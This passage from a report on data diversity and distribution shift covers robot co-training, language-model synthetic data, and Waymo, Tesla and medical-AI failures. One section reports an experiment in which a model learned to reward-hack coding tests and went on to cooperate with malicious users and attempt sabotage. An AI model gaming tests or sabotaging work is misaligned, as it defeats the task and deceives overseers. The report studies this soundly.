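They tested this recipe on two more tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger. Four people collected all the data in one afternoon. In eight new environments with new objects, the robot succeeded in 87.5% of towel trials and 90% of charger trials, similar to the 85% for pouring and 92.5% for the mouse. Success rates varied considerably between environments, with standard deviations of 10 to 19 percentage points.

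The recipe depends on a good image encoder. The pouring policy scored 0.90 with a large pretrained DINOv2 encoder, 0.66 with the smallest version, and 0.03 when the large encoder started from random weights. So 32 environments may be far too few for a network without pretraining. The encoder also had to adapt to the task, because the policy scored zero when the encoder was left unchanged. In the simulated driving tests described earlier, however, an unchanged DINOv2 encoder performed better under strong shifts than fully fine-tuned ones.

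The experiments also treat an environment as a single unit, so they don't show whether the lighting, the background or the clutter mattered most. They still give the van's firm a reason to send its test vans to new streets instead of repeating familiar routes.

### Adding simulated demonstrations

Robot demonstrations are expensive, so roboticists have long tried to replace them with simulation. In 2017, Tobin and colleagues trained a network to locate objects using simulated scenes with random textures, lights and camera positions, then used it to guide a real robot's grasp. In 2019, researchers at OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn a Rubik's cube in a simulator whose settings varied more widely as the policy improved. Both were early successes of domain randomisation, but researchers still had to choose what to vary and often by how much.

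Many researchers now train on simulated and real demonstrations together, which they call co-training. The synthetic share, *s*, is the weight of the simulated demonstrations in the loss. Some papers report the weight of the real ones instead, which is 1−*s*.

Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim-and-Real Co-Training*, tried this on six tasks. They used 50 real demonstrations per task for a robot arm in a kitchen and 20 for a humanoid robot at a table. The simulated data came from existing kitchen and countertop simulations made without the real tasks in mind, and from "digital cousins", which had the same goal and kinds of object as the real task but did not copy the scene exactly. A program turned small numbers of human demonstrations in the simulator into thousands by adapting the movements to new object positions. The table gives success rates in per cent.

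| Training data | Object to sink | Object to cabinet | Close door | Move cup | Move milk | Pour ball | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 44 | 38 | 10 | 65 | 50 | 65 | 45.3 |
| Real and existing simulations | 58 | 53 | 100 | 80 | 80 | 70 | 73.5 |
| Real and digital cousins | 67 | 72 | 100 | 95 | 70 | 85 | 81.5 |
| All three | 72 | 72 | 100 | 85 | 80 | 90 | 83.2 |

The paper reports an average of 76.8% for the existing simulations, which doesn't match the average of its six task results. Without the door task, using all the data raises the average by 27 points instead of 38.

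In a more direct test of distribution shift, the researchers removed all real demonstrations in which the object stood in the middle of the work area, but kept such cases in the simulation. The simulation therefore covered a known gap in the real data. In tests with the object in the middle, adding simulated data raised the arm's success rate from 11% to 28% and the humanoid's from 43% to 100%. On unfamiliar objects, it raised the arm's success rate from 33% to 50% and the humanoid's from 10% to 80%.

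The simulated camera had to be in roughly the same position as the real one. Success in the cup task fell from 95% to 70% when the simulator's default view was used instead of one close to the real camera's. The match did not have to be exact, since the simulator did not model the fisheye distortion of the humanoid's real camera.

### How much simulation to use

Simulated demonstrations help most when real ones are scarce. In *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining Of Diffusion Policies For Planar Pushing*, Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had a robot push a T-shaped block into a target position. With 10 real demonstrations, the best mixture of real and simulated data raised success from 2 to 14 of 20 trials. With 50, it raised success from 10 to 19. With 150, the policy trained on real data alone succeeded every time, so simulated data could not measurably improve it. The number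 of real demonstrations beyond which simulation stops helping depends on the task. On a harder task with four combinations of containers, Maddukuri and colleagues still found a benefit with 400 real demonstrations.

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies* (Lei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used three tasks that need more precise or longer movements: fitting a nut, hanging up a mug and tidying a mug away. *HyperSim* used the bin task with π0, a robot model pretrained on a large amount of other data. The table compares these results.

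| Work | Task | Real and simulated demonstrations | Success, real only | Success, mixed | Best synthetic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maddukuri and colleagues | Moving a cup | 20 and 1,000 | 65% | 95% | 99% |
| Wei and colleagues | Pushing a block | 10 and up to 2,000 | 10% | 70% | Varied with the amount of data |
| Wei and colleagues | Pushing a block | 50 and up to 2,000 | 50% | 95% | Varied with the amount of data |
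| Lei and colleagues | Three tasks | 50 and about 3,000 per task | 28% | 51% | 90–98%, depending on the task |
| Dong and colleagues | Sorting from a bin | 35 and 400 | 70% | 95% | Slightly below 100% (the only setting) |

These shares are much higher than the 25% that worked best for the camouflaged vehicles. Even at 99%, though, each real demonstration in the cup task still appears about half as often in training as each simulated one. At 50%, each would appear 50 times as often, and a large network could memorise all twenty real demonstrations. Shares above 99% made the real data too rare, and success fell from 95% to as low as 60%. Performance in the pushing task also dropped sharply as the real share approached zero.

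Lei and colleagues derive a rule of thumb from a simplified model. With *N* real and *M* simulated demonstrations, and *N* much smaller than *M*, the share should lie between

$$1-\sqrt{N/M}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{M}{N+M}.$$

The upper limit is the share that results from combining all the data without weights. For their own tasks, the rule gives 87% to 98%, while their simulated tests favoured 70% to 98%. For the cup task, it gives 86% to 98%, and the best share was just outside this range. The rule may help a developer decide which shares to try first, but the developer still has to compare several on the real robot.

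The success rates should be interpreted cautiously because they come from few trials and use different definitions of success. *HyperSim* reports that π0 succeeded in 95% of trials within three attempts. On the first attempt, it succeeded in 75% of trials with the mixed data and 70% with the real data alone, a difference of one trial in 20. ACT, a smaller policy without such pretraining, gained more from the mixed data, with first-attempt success rising from 45% to 65%. With simulated data alone, π0 succeeded in 75% of trials within three attempts and ACT in only 25%. *Robot Control Stack* (Jülg, Krack and colleagues, 2025) also reports that adding synthetic data substantially improved π0's performance on a real robot.

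Adding simulated data can't make up for a lack of real demonstrations indefinitely. Wei and colleagues repeated their pushing experiment with a second simulator as the target environment in place of the real world, which let them run 200 trials per policy. The success rate eventually stopped rising as they added simulated data, but it levelled off higher when they used more data from the target environment. In their fitted formula, doubling the simulated data lowers the average squared error of the predicted movements by 18%, while doubling the target data lowers it by 33%. However, Lin and colleagues found that this error often doesn't correlate with success on a real robot.

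Wei et al. and Lei et al. both got better results from mixing simulated and real data than from training on simulation first and then tuning on real data. For the warehouse pallets, pretraining on simulation had usually worked slightly better.

### Why a visible difference can help

In the experiment with two simulators, simulated images that looked exactly like real ones were the most useful only when the physics also matched. When the physics differed, making the images identical slightly lowered success. Giving the policy a label that identified each example's simulator reversed this drop.

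The theory of learning from two domains explains why. If a block slides further in one simulator than in the other, the same image requires a different push in each, so no single policy can be right in both and the joint error λ is high. One network can learn both rules if the simulators look different or a label identifies them. For pushing, Wei and colleagues conclude that accurate physics may matter more than realistic images. Their policy was 15.5% better when the simulated physics matched the target than when it had the smallest mismatch they tested. Tasks with a firm grip may depend less on accurate physics.

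A simple classifier could tell simulated from real inputs with 74% to 93% accuracy using the values in the trained policies' final layer. In a real trial, most of the predicted movements were closest to movements from the real demonstrations, although simulated demonstrations outnumbered real ones ten to one. The simulated demonstrations mainly filled in for situations missing from the real ones.

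Lei and colleagues describe this mathematically. In an idealised policy, the influence of the real data on a decision is

$$\hat w_{real}=\frac{(1-s)\,p_{real}}{(1-s)\,p_{real}+s\,p_{sim}}.$$

Here $p_{real}$ and $p_{sim}$ are the densities of real and simulated demonstrations around the current situation and movement, as the network represents them. Suppose *s* is 0.9. If the network represents simulation and reality completely differently, $p_{sim}$ is close to zero in a real situation and $\hat w_{real}$ is close to 1, so the policy learns nothing from simulation. If it represents them identically and the densities are equal, $\hat w_{real}$ is only 0.1, and the robot mostly makes movements that suit the simulator. A representation between these extremes is more useful. If real demonstrations are 20 times as dense as simulated ones around a familiar real situation, $\hat w_{real}$ is 0.69,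 but where real demonstrations are missing, the policy relies on the simulated ones.

They tested this by training a network to represent the two domains similarly while also giving it a domain label. With the best share chosen for each task, the real robot succeeded in 63 of 90 trials (70%) using this method, compared with 46 using ordinary co-training. The paper's text gives the higher figure as about 74%. Choosing the share after seeing the results favours both methods, but the new method also did better at each of the three fixed shares.

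### Synthetic shares for language models

In *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training*, Du, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested how much generated text can safely be used to train language models. They fine-tuned four models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters on five tasks, including school mathematics and programming, and replaced 0% to 50% of the training examples with each model's own unfiltered output. From about 300 training runs, they concluded that up to 20% generated text is safe and that performance declines faster beyond 30%.

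The paper's numbers don't support such a precise threshold. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model with 30% synthetic data, one table lists mathematics accuracy after the first round as 19.3% and another as 23.8%. Accuracy without synthetic data was 24.1%, so the model lost either a fifth of its accuracy or almost none. The claim that a model's confidence becomes unreliable before its accuracy falls depends on the 23.8% figure. The safe share of synthetic data for the largest model is about 16% by the paper's formula but 27% in its text. The main experiment should have taken 90 runs (five tasks, six shares and three repetitions), but the paper reports about 180.

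Raising the synthetic share also removed real examples, so some of the decline may come from losing real data. The paper describes no comparison that used the same reduced number of real examples without synthetic ones.

Even if the numbers were consistent, the result would apply only to unfiltered text from the model being trained, which adds no outside information. Selection adds information when a program runs the generated code and keeps only what passes its tests, or checks mathematical answers against known solutions. The safe share of unchecked text is therefore little help in estimating the safe share of checked text.

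### The coin at the end of the level

In all these experiments, the demonstrations or correct answers made the task clear, even when the training data lacked some conditions. In reinforcement learning, an agent instead tries actions and receives rewards, and different goals can earn the same reward throughout training. The agent may then remain skilful in new conditions but pursue the wrong goal. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

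The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right. They then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles competently, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

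Getting the coin and running to the end earned the same reward in every training level, so training did not favor getting the coin. The levels already varied in layout, because the game generates a new one for each. More levels like these would not have helped, since the coin would still have been at the end.

Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents with the coin in a random place in a small fraction of the levels. These agents missed the coin much less often, and they missed it less as the fraction grew. A small fraction can be enough because an agent that misses the coin whenever it is moved, say in 2% of the levels, loses 2% of the possible reward, and training can recover that reward only by making the agent go for the coin.

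This is similar to Waterbirds, where the data could be balanced because it included a few birds against the wrong background. In both cases, someone had to know which two things were confounded in the data. In the CoinRun experiment this was known because the confound was deliberate. Counting the layouts, obstacles and enemies covered in training would not have revealed it.

In another game from the same work, agents collect keys to open chests and receive a reward only for opening chests. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When keys were plentiful, agents went on collecting more than they could use. The ratio of keys to chests in training was enough to teach agents the wrong goal, even though no object had a fixed position.

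The van's firm could have the same problem if its drivers stopped for pedestrians only at marked crossings. A driving policy might learn to stop for crossings instead of for people, and it would pass every test at crossings where someone was waiting. Recordings of empty crossings, and of people stepping into the road elsewhere, would distinguish the two rules. But the firm would have to think to include them, and for safety it would have to simulate or stage most of the scenes with people stepping into the road.

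### Safety training that covers more than chat

Language models now write and run programs as well as answer questions, so their safety training can have the same kind of gap. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic described one in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model information about reward hacking, or earning the reward without doing the task, for example by making a program's tests pass without solving the problem. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on coding tasks where such tricks worked.

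The model learned the tricks and also began to behave worse in other ways, such as cooperating with malicious users and attempting sabotage in some coding tasks. The researchers then applied ordinary safety training, which rewards responses that people or other models judge to be better, using prompts that resembled ordinary chat. Afterwards the model behaved well in chat-like tests but still showed misaligned behaviour in agentic tasks, where a model uses tools to carry out a series of actions. More diverse safety training reduced the problem.

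As in CoinRun, the narrow training data fitted two rules, here "behave well" and "behave well in chat". This comparison is only an interpretation, since the experiment doesn't reveal what rule the model learned. The researchers also made reward hacking likely on purpose, so the result shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how often.

Besides diversity, two other measures were effective. One was preventing the reward hacking. The other was telling the model during training that the tricks were acceptable in that setting. The model still used them, but no longer generalised to other misaligned behaviour. A developer who can't list every situation in which a model will act may find it easier to remove a known fault from the training tasks than to cover all its consequences.

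The robot experiments suggest one reason narrow safety training might fail. The pushing policies did better when they could tell simulation from reality, because the two required different movements. A language model can easily tell a chat from a coding task, so training can improve its behaviour in one without changing it in the other. Developers want the model to meet the same safety standards in both, and more varied examples make it harder for the model to fit the data with a separate rule for each setting.

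## What deployed systems show

Researchers can train two copies of a network on different data, keep everything else the same and compare the errors. Companies that run deployed systems rarely publish such comparisons. They often change the data, software and maps together, then count incidents in uncontrolled conditions. But those conditions are real, and a large fleet encounters situations that no experimenter would have thought to set up. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, provides over half a million trips a week, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*. At that rate, a condition that occurs once in a million trips turns up about every two weeks.

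### What incident records leave out

A count of accidents means little without the distance driven. *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company put more cars on the road, while the fleet's crash rate per million miles was falling. For example, if accidents triple while mileage quadruples, the rate falls by a quarter.

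The most serious crashes may also be the most likely to be missing from the records. A letter published by the Office of Senator Markey points out that when a crash destroys a Tesla's communication system, the company's automatic reporting receives no data.

A low average crash rate can also hide a weakness in a rare condition. Outsiders can seldom check whether that condition was missing from the training data, because companies such as Waymo and Tesla don't publish their full training data. An incident shows that a system failed in some condition, but not that training on more examples of it would have prevented the failure.

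### A flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, the car detected water that might be impassable and drove on at reduced speed (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). The flood swept it away, The Washington Times (2026) reported, and no one was injured. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. NHTSA's letter, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), describes the defect as software that may let a vehicle slow and then drive into standing water on faster roads.

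The car had detected the water, but perception may still have contributed to the failure, because ten centimetres of muddy water can look much like a metre of it. Recordings of floods with measured depths might have improved the car's depth estimates. However, a rule to stop whenever the depth is uncertain would have kept the car out of the water without any new data, though it would also have caused some needless stops in front of puddles. The recall report doesn't establish whether perception or the driving rules were the main problem, and its field for the cause is blank.

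Waymo's interim remedy, introduced the same day, used weather-related controls and map changes to exclude more of the conditions in which a fast road might flood. This shrinks the operating domain without changing what the model has learned. The choice is weak evidence about the cause, since a company can restrict its service within hours but needs much longer to collect data and retrain. The final remedy was still under development in May. That month, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The first restrictions may have left gaps.

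### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo extended its service to freeways in 2025. In June 2026 it recalled 3,871 vehicles because they might drive at speed into construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 cases. In six, in Phoenix in April, cars did not recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into planned roadworks. In the other seven, all on 18 May in the San Francisco Bay Area, cars drove between the cones that marked a closed lane.

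Waymo attributes the defect to giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. More pictures of closed ramps could plausibly have helped in Phoenix, but in the Bay Area a car might have recognised the cones and still treated something in its own lane as the greater danger. Waymo's new software addressed both possible causes by improving recognition and changing the priorities, and it also slowed the car when it might be in a construction zone. Waymo also improved its advance identification of planned roadworks and gave its remote staff more means to help. Because Waymo made all these changes at once, nobody could tell from later incidents which one had worked.

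Freeway service began to resume on 25 June. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. Waymo then stopped driving on freeways elsewhere too and filed a new recall covering 4,488 vehicles. The company says none of these incidents caused a collision or injury. It was still working on the remedy when it announced the recall.

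The autumn incidents show that the June update did not remove the problem, though it may have lowered the rate considerably. There were 13 cases in the 38 days up to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days up to 9 November. These counts don't show whether the rate fell, because Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the spring and mentioned further events besides the 13 in its June report, and the recall documents don't include freeway mileage for either period.

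### School buses and hand signals

The clearest case of a faulty decision rule is an earlier one. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes set off again while the bus's red lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) mentions a design feature meant to keep the cars from obstructing priority vehicles, which include school buses. According to the recall documents quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, the software could classify a waiting car as being in the bus's way and drive it on to clear the path. Since a car that yields to a bus has already recognised it, training on more pictures of school buses would not have changed this rule.

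The rule may not be the whole explanation. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Reuters report, NHTSA has opened an inquiry into whether the software update failed, and most of the violations came after Waymo said the fix was in place.

The same report describes another recall from November 2026. A Waymo car followed a police officer's directions at an intersection, something temporarily obstructed the officer, and the car was involved in a collision. The right action depended on what the car had seen a moment earlier, so recorded or simulated sequences in which the officer disappears behind a lorry might have helped, while more single images of police officers probably would not have.

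### Waymo's generated scenes

Two months before the San Antonio flood, Waymo (2026) presented the Waymo World Model, a generative simulator built on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general model for producing interactive 3D environments. Engineers can control a scene through written instructions, the layout of roads and other traffic, or the simulated car's driving actions. The simulator produces both camera images and lidar points. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, snow on palm trees and a flooded suburban cul-de-sac with floating furniture.

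Genie 3 learned from a very large and varied collection of videos, so it can add information about events that Waymo's cars never recorded. The simulator's lidar output for these events is harder to trust. Waymo trained the simulator further to turn knowledge from ordinary video into lidar points, but if no Waymo car has scanned a flooded street, Waymo has no real points to compare with the generated ones. Water is also difficult to measure with lidar, because a smooth surface reflects much of the laser pulse away from the sensor.

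Little public information exists about how Waymo uses these scenes. Waymo writes that simulation lets its driving system master complex situations before it meets them on the road, and that the rare scenes provide a stricter safety benchmark. These statements could refer to training, testing or both. Bloomberg Law's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) says the purpose is training on unusual situations, but it is paraphrasing the company. Waymo doesn't say whether the software on its cars in April was trained on any generated scenes, and it doesn't compare driving performance with and without such scenes.

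The recalls don't show whether synthetic data protects against distribution shift. Waymo had simulated floods and its car still drove into one, but the flood scenes may not have been used to train that software. If they were, they may have helped the car detect the water, which it did. Waymo's low crash rate doesn't prove the value of simulation either.

### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

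Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" (FSD) is a driver-assistance system, so the human driver has to supervise it and take over when it fails. It relies on cameras alone. Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021 and added software that is supposed to detect when a camera's view has deteriorated and warn the driver. This software monitors one part of the sensor state at run time.

NHTSA began investigating Tesla's FSD in October 2024, after four reported crashes in poor visibility. By March 2026 the agency had identified nine incidents, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) says that in the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. In other crashes that the agency found in Tesla's responses, FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected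 it.

Tesla began to develop an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine incidents if the cars had had it. The agency did not know when Tesla had released the update or to which cars. It also believes crashes may be under-reported, because limits in Tesla's data and labels prevented the company from identifying them uniformly.

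On 18 March 2026 NHTSA moved the case to an engineering analysis, a more thorough stage that can precede a recall but isn't a finding of a defect. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) estimates that 3,203,754 vehicles are affected and adds six more incidents. The concern now covers both the original monitor and the updated one. On 2 July the agency sent Tesla a list of questions, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). It also requests an internal document called "Radar Saves Us", according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026). The document's title is suggestive but doesn't establish what it contains. On 6 August NHTSA gave Tesla more time for some of its answers (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026).

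Whether more diverse training data could have prevented these crashes depends on how much of the scene the cameras still recorded. In thin fog, a car ahead is still faintly visible in the image, and a network trained on more foggy images may learn to find it. In direct glare, pixels can saturate, so they have the same maximum value whatever is in front of the camera. No training set would let a network find a car in those pixels. Engineers could still train a monitor to recognise the glare and warn the driver sooner, if they had images labelled by the state of the camera. Radar would add a measurement that doesn't depend on visible light, but adding it changes the sensors rather than the data.

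Tesla claimed in April 2025 to have solved the problem of glare with what it calls direct photon counting. The name suggests that the network uses raw sensor values instead of processed images. NHTSA mentions the claim but reports no test of it.

### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

In medicine, researchers can sometimes obtain a system's training data and examine why it failed. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) is a well-known early example. It used about 158,000 existing chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and Indiana University's hospitals, so it tested transfer between real hospitals but not a deployed system.

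The measure was the AUC, the probability that a model gives a random image with pneumonia a higher score than a random image without it. A model trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images together reached 0.931 on new images from those two sources but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. Adding a second hospital made the training data more diverse, but part of what the model learned did not help on the Indiana images.

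The reason was that 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH images. Mount Sinai therefore supplied roughly nine in ten of the pneumonia images in the pooled data, but only two in ten of the others. Ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 for pneumonia. Networks could identify the hospital system from an image with over 99.9% accuracy, so this shortcut was easy to learn.

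Zech and colleagues then drew samples in which both sources had the same rate of pneumonia. A model trained on these did about as well on images from Indiana as on images from the training hospitals. When they made the rate ten times higher at one source, the model improved on images from the training hospitals but not on those from Indiana. This is the same kind of misleading correlation as in the Waterbirds experiments, and it can arise when data sources are combined without checking the proportions.

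### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina had done well on stored images. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) followed its introduction in eleven Thai clinics, where it rejected 393 of 1,838 images (21%) in the first six months as too poor to grade. Nurses often took the photographs in rooms that they could not darken properly. Patients whose images were rejected were to be referred to a specialist, sometimes far away, even when a nurse could see nothing wrong. Slow internet connections also delayed results.

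Training on more images from poorly lit rooms might have let the system grade some of the images it rejected. But rejecting an image is correct when it is too blurred to show small lesions, and in those cases better lighting would help more than additional training images. The referral rule and the internet connection were unrelated to training data.

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (2022), by Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues, reports a later, larger evaluation of 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites. The system detected sight-threatening disease with 94.7% accuracy, similar to that of retina specialists. But 31.5% of the patients were referred for eye disease, poor eyesight or images the system could not grade, so an accurate tool can still create a lot of work for the specialists it was meant to relieve.

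### Breast screening at many sites

Mammography systems have had larger and more recent evaluations. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covered 463,094 women at 12 German sites. Radiologists who used AI support found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women for further tests. The radiologists chose when to use the system, so the two groups of women may have differed in ways that the statistical adjustment missed.

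A Swedish trial avoided this problem by randomly assigning about 106,000 women to screening with AI support or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it. This is strong evidence that the tool helped in that programme, but the trial did not test the effect of diverse training data. Testing that would require both groups to use AI, with different training sets.

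*Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance in Breast Cancer Screening* (de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues, 2023) tested a commercial system at a new site, using stored images from a Scottish screening programme. With its preset threshold, the system would have recalled 48% of the women, compared with the 5% the programme had actually recalled. Adjusting the threshold to local images reduced this to 13%. A software upgrade on the mammography machines also roughly tripled the system's recall rate, so each software version needed its own threshold.

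Training on images from both versions of the machine's software might have reduced the jump, as the experiments on changed image processing suggest. Resetting the threshold using local images with known outcomes was enough to correct it, but someone had to notice that the software had changed.

### Which failures wider data might have prevented

| Failure | What wider data might have improved | What they would have left unchanged |
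|---|---|---|
| Waymo, flooded road | Judging the depth of the water | The rule for driving on when unsure |
| Waymo, ramps in Phoenix | Recognising closure signs | Missing information about planned roadworks |
| Waymo, cones in the Bay Area | Recognising the zone, if that was the cause | The priority given to other hazards |
| Waymo, school buses | Probably little | The rule about not obstructing the bus |
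| Tesla, poor visibility | Detecting faint vehicles and degraded cameras | Saturated pixels and the lack of a second type of sensor |
| Pneumonia detection | Transfer to a third hospital, if the data were balanced | Differences between hospitals that the data did not include |
| Thai eye clinics | Grading of moderately dark images | Room lighting, internet and the referral rule |
| Scottish mammograms | Stability across software versions | The need to check the threshold at each site |

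The middle column contains judgements about plausibility, not findings. Only the pneumonia work varied the training data and measured the result. The failures that best match the controlled experiments are cases of covariate shift, such as a car in thin fog or a mammogram from upgraded software. Most of the Waymo cases involve a series of steps from detection to decision, and experiments on image classifiers cover only the first step.

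Companies could learn more from their incidents than they publish. If the delivery van's firm stores the sensor data from every incident, it can replay the data through two detectors that differ only in their training data and see which one finds the pedestrian. Tesla's estimate that its update might have affected three of nine crashes is a rough version of this test for a software change, although the estimate is the company's own. Replays are less useful for testing driving decisions, because once the new software brakes earlier, the recording no longer shows what would have happened next.

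The firm could also install the retrained detector in a random half of its vans. This would give it a real control group, but incidents are rare, so the trial would be slow. Suppose the vans with the old detector have ten incidents in a year and the vans with the retrained detector have five. If the detectors were equally good and each incident was equally likely to fall in either half, the vans with the retrained detector would have five or fewer of the fifteen incidents about 15% of the time. Even half as many incidents would therefore be weak evidence, and the firm would need to run a longer trial or measure something that happens more often, such as the detector losing sight of a pedestrian for half a second.

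## What safety standards and assurance methods ask for

The van's firm has to judge its data before it has a fleet for trials. Standards and guidance can help, because they record what experienced engineers consider sufficient. They are weaker evidence than an experiment, since engineers may recommend a sensible practice without anyone having measured its effect. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers in healthcare, the car industry and aerospace have applied AMLAS, an assurance method from the University of York. It shows that developers can carry out the method, but not that the resulting systems have fewer accidents.

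### How a safety case uses data

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. Engineers often draw it as a tree, with the main claim at the top divided into smaller claims until each is narrow enough for evidence to support it.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* provides a ready-made branch for data. Its top claim is that the data used to develop and verify the model are sufficient. Two claims support it:

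- The data requirements are good enough, so that data which meet them make it possible to train a model that meets its safety requirements.
- The data do meet these requirements. Developers argue this separately for relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy, with test results or records for each.

Good data makes a safe model "possible" but can't guarantee one, because training can still go wrong. The model therefore needs its own tests.

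The argument covers three data sets. Developers train on the first and use the second to choose among their models. The third, the verification data, stays hidden from them, and the people who collect it look for realistic ways to make the model fail. *AMLAS* justifies the secrecy by pointing out that developers who know which image causes a failure can find a model that gets this image right but still fails on similar ones.

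The data sets also have to be independent. Abrecht and colleagues warn that nearly identical frames from one video can end up in both training and test data, which makes a model look better than it is. The van's firm should therefore assign whole routes or depots to one set or the other, instead of dividing the images at random.

Meeting these requirements takes a lot of work. The safety case in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* has 34 pieces of evidence, even though SMIRK's developers had excluded almost every difficult condition.

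### A data argument for the delivery van

Suppose the firm claims that its data are sufficient for a pedestrian detector that works all year on the van's routes, whether the lens is clean, dirty or out of focus, and even when the camera runs at high gain. The table outlines the argument for the second of the two supporting claims.

| Property | Requirement | Evidence | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
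| Relevance | Images come from the van's own type of camera and mounting, or the firm justifies the difference | A log of camera, lens, position and firmware for every recording | Next year's firmware may process images differently |
| Completeness | Every sensor state occurs at every time of day and in every kind of weather | Coverage counts | "Dirty" includes both a film of dust and a lump of mud |
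| Balance | Unlit streets make up 29% of the images, because mistakes there do the most harm | Counts and error rates for each condition | The 29% depends on estimates of severity |
| Accuracy | Labels mark the edge of each pedestrian nearest the road, to within 50 cm | Two people label a sample independently; staff check the camera's calibration | Both people may overlook someone in the dark |

The argument is weakest for a dirty lens on an unlit street. The firm has few such recordings and may have to fill the gap with simulated dirt. Labellers can hardly see the pedestrians, and a missed pedestrian is likely to do more harm there than elsewhere. All four properties are therefore in doubt for the same images. A single coverage or accuracy figure for the whole data set would hide this, so the firm should report this condition separately. If the evidence remains thin, it could keep vans with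 dirty lenses off unlit streets, although it would then need a reliable way to detect the dirt.

Testing every combination separately is hardly feasible. Suppose the firm wants 95% confidence that the detector finds at least 93% of pedestrians in each of the 480 combinations of light, weather, road and sensor state. The smallest test that could show this has 42 independent pedestrians per combination, about 20,000 in all, and allows no misses. But a detector that finds 97% of pedestrians would pass in only 28% of the combinations ($0.97^{42}\approx 0.28$). The firm needs either far larger tests or a reason to pool similar combinations. Pooling relies on the assumption that their error rates are similar, which the safety case should include.

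The other supporting claim, that the requirements are good enough, is harder to defend. *AMLAS* suggests supporting it with expert review and statistical analysis. The firm could also train one detector with dirty-lens images and another without them, then compare the two on real dirty-lens recordings. If the images make no difference, meeting the requirement for them is poor evidence of safety.

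### Sensors and simulation in York's guidance

*AMLAS* addresses sensor variation in two places. It counts sensor failure among the changes a robust model should cope with. It also gives a sample requirement for a British X-ray system, that training images represent the types of machine used in British hospitals. Such a requirement keeps irrelevant images out of the data, but it goes out of date when a hospital buys a new machine. That change can be serious, as it was with the eye clinic's second scanner.

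The guidance mentions sensor states, but its main example of checking completeness leaves out the condition of the camera. The example is a detector for 43 kinds of road sign, with seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of occlusion, which makes 16,856 combinations. Adding the van's four sensor states would raise the number to 67,424. The guidance accepts that most practical systems can't cover everything, but developers have to identify the gaps and explain why the system is still safe.

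The guidance allows simulated and augmented data where real recordings would be too dangerous or expensive, or where the system doesn't exist yet. Developers have to record the simulator's settings, identify where it differs from reality and show that these differences don't matter for safety. The simulator may also need separate approval, as some software tools do in aerospace. For augmented medical scans, one suggested check is for a clinician to review a random sample. This review would reveal impossible anatomy but probably not a subtle error in the noise.

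### Standards for road vehicles

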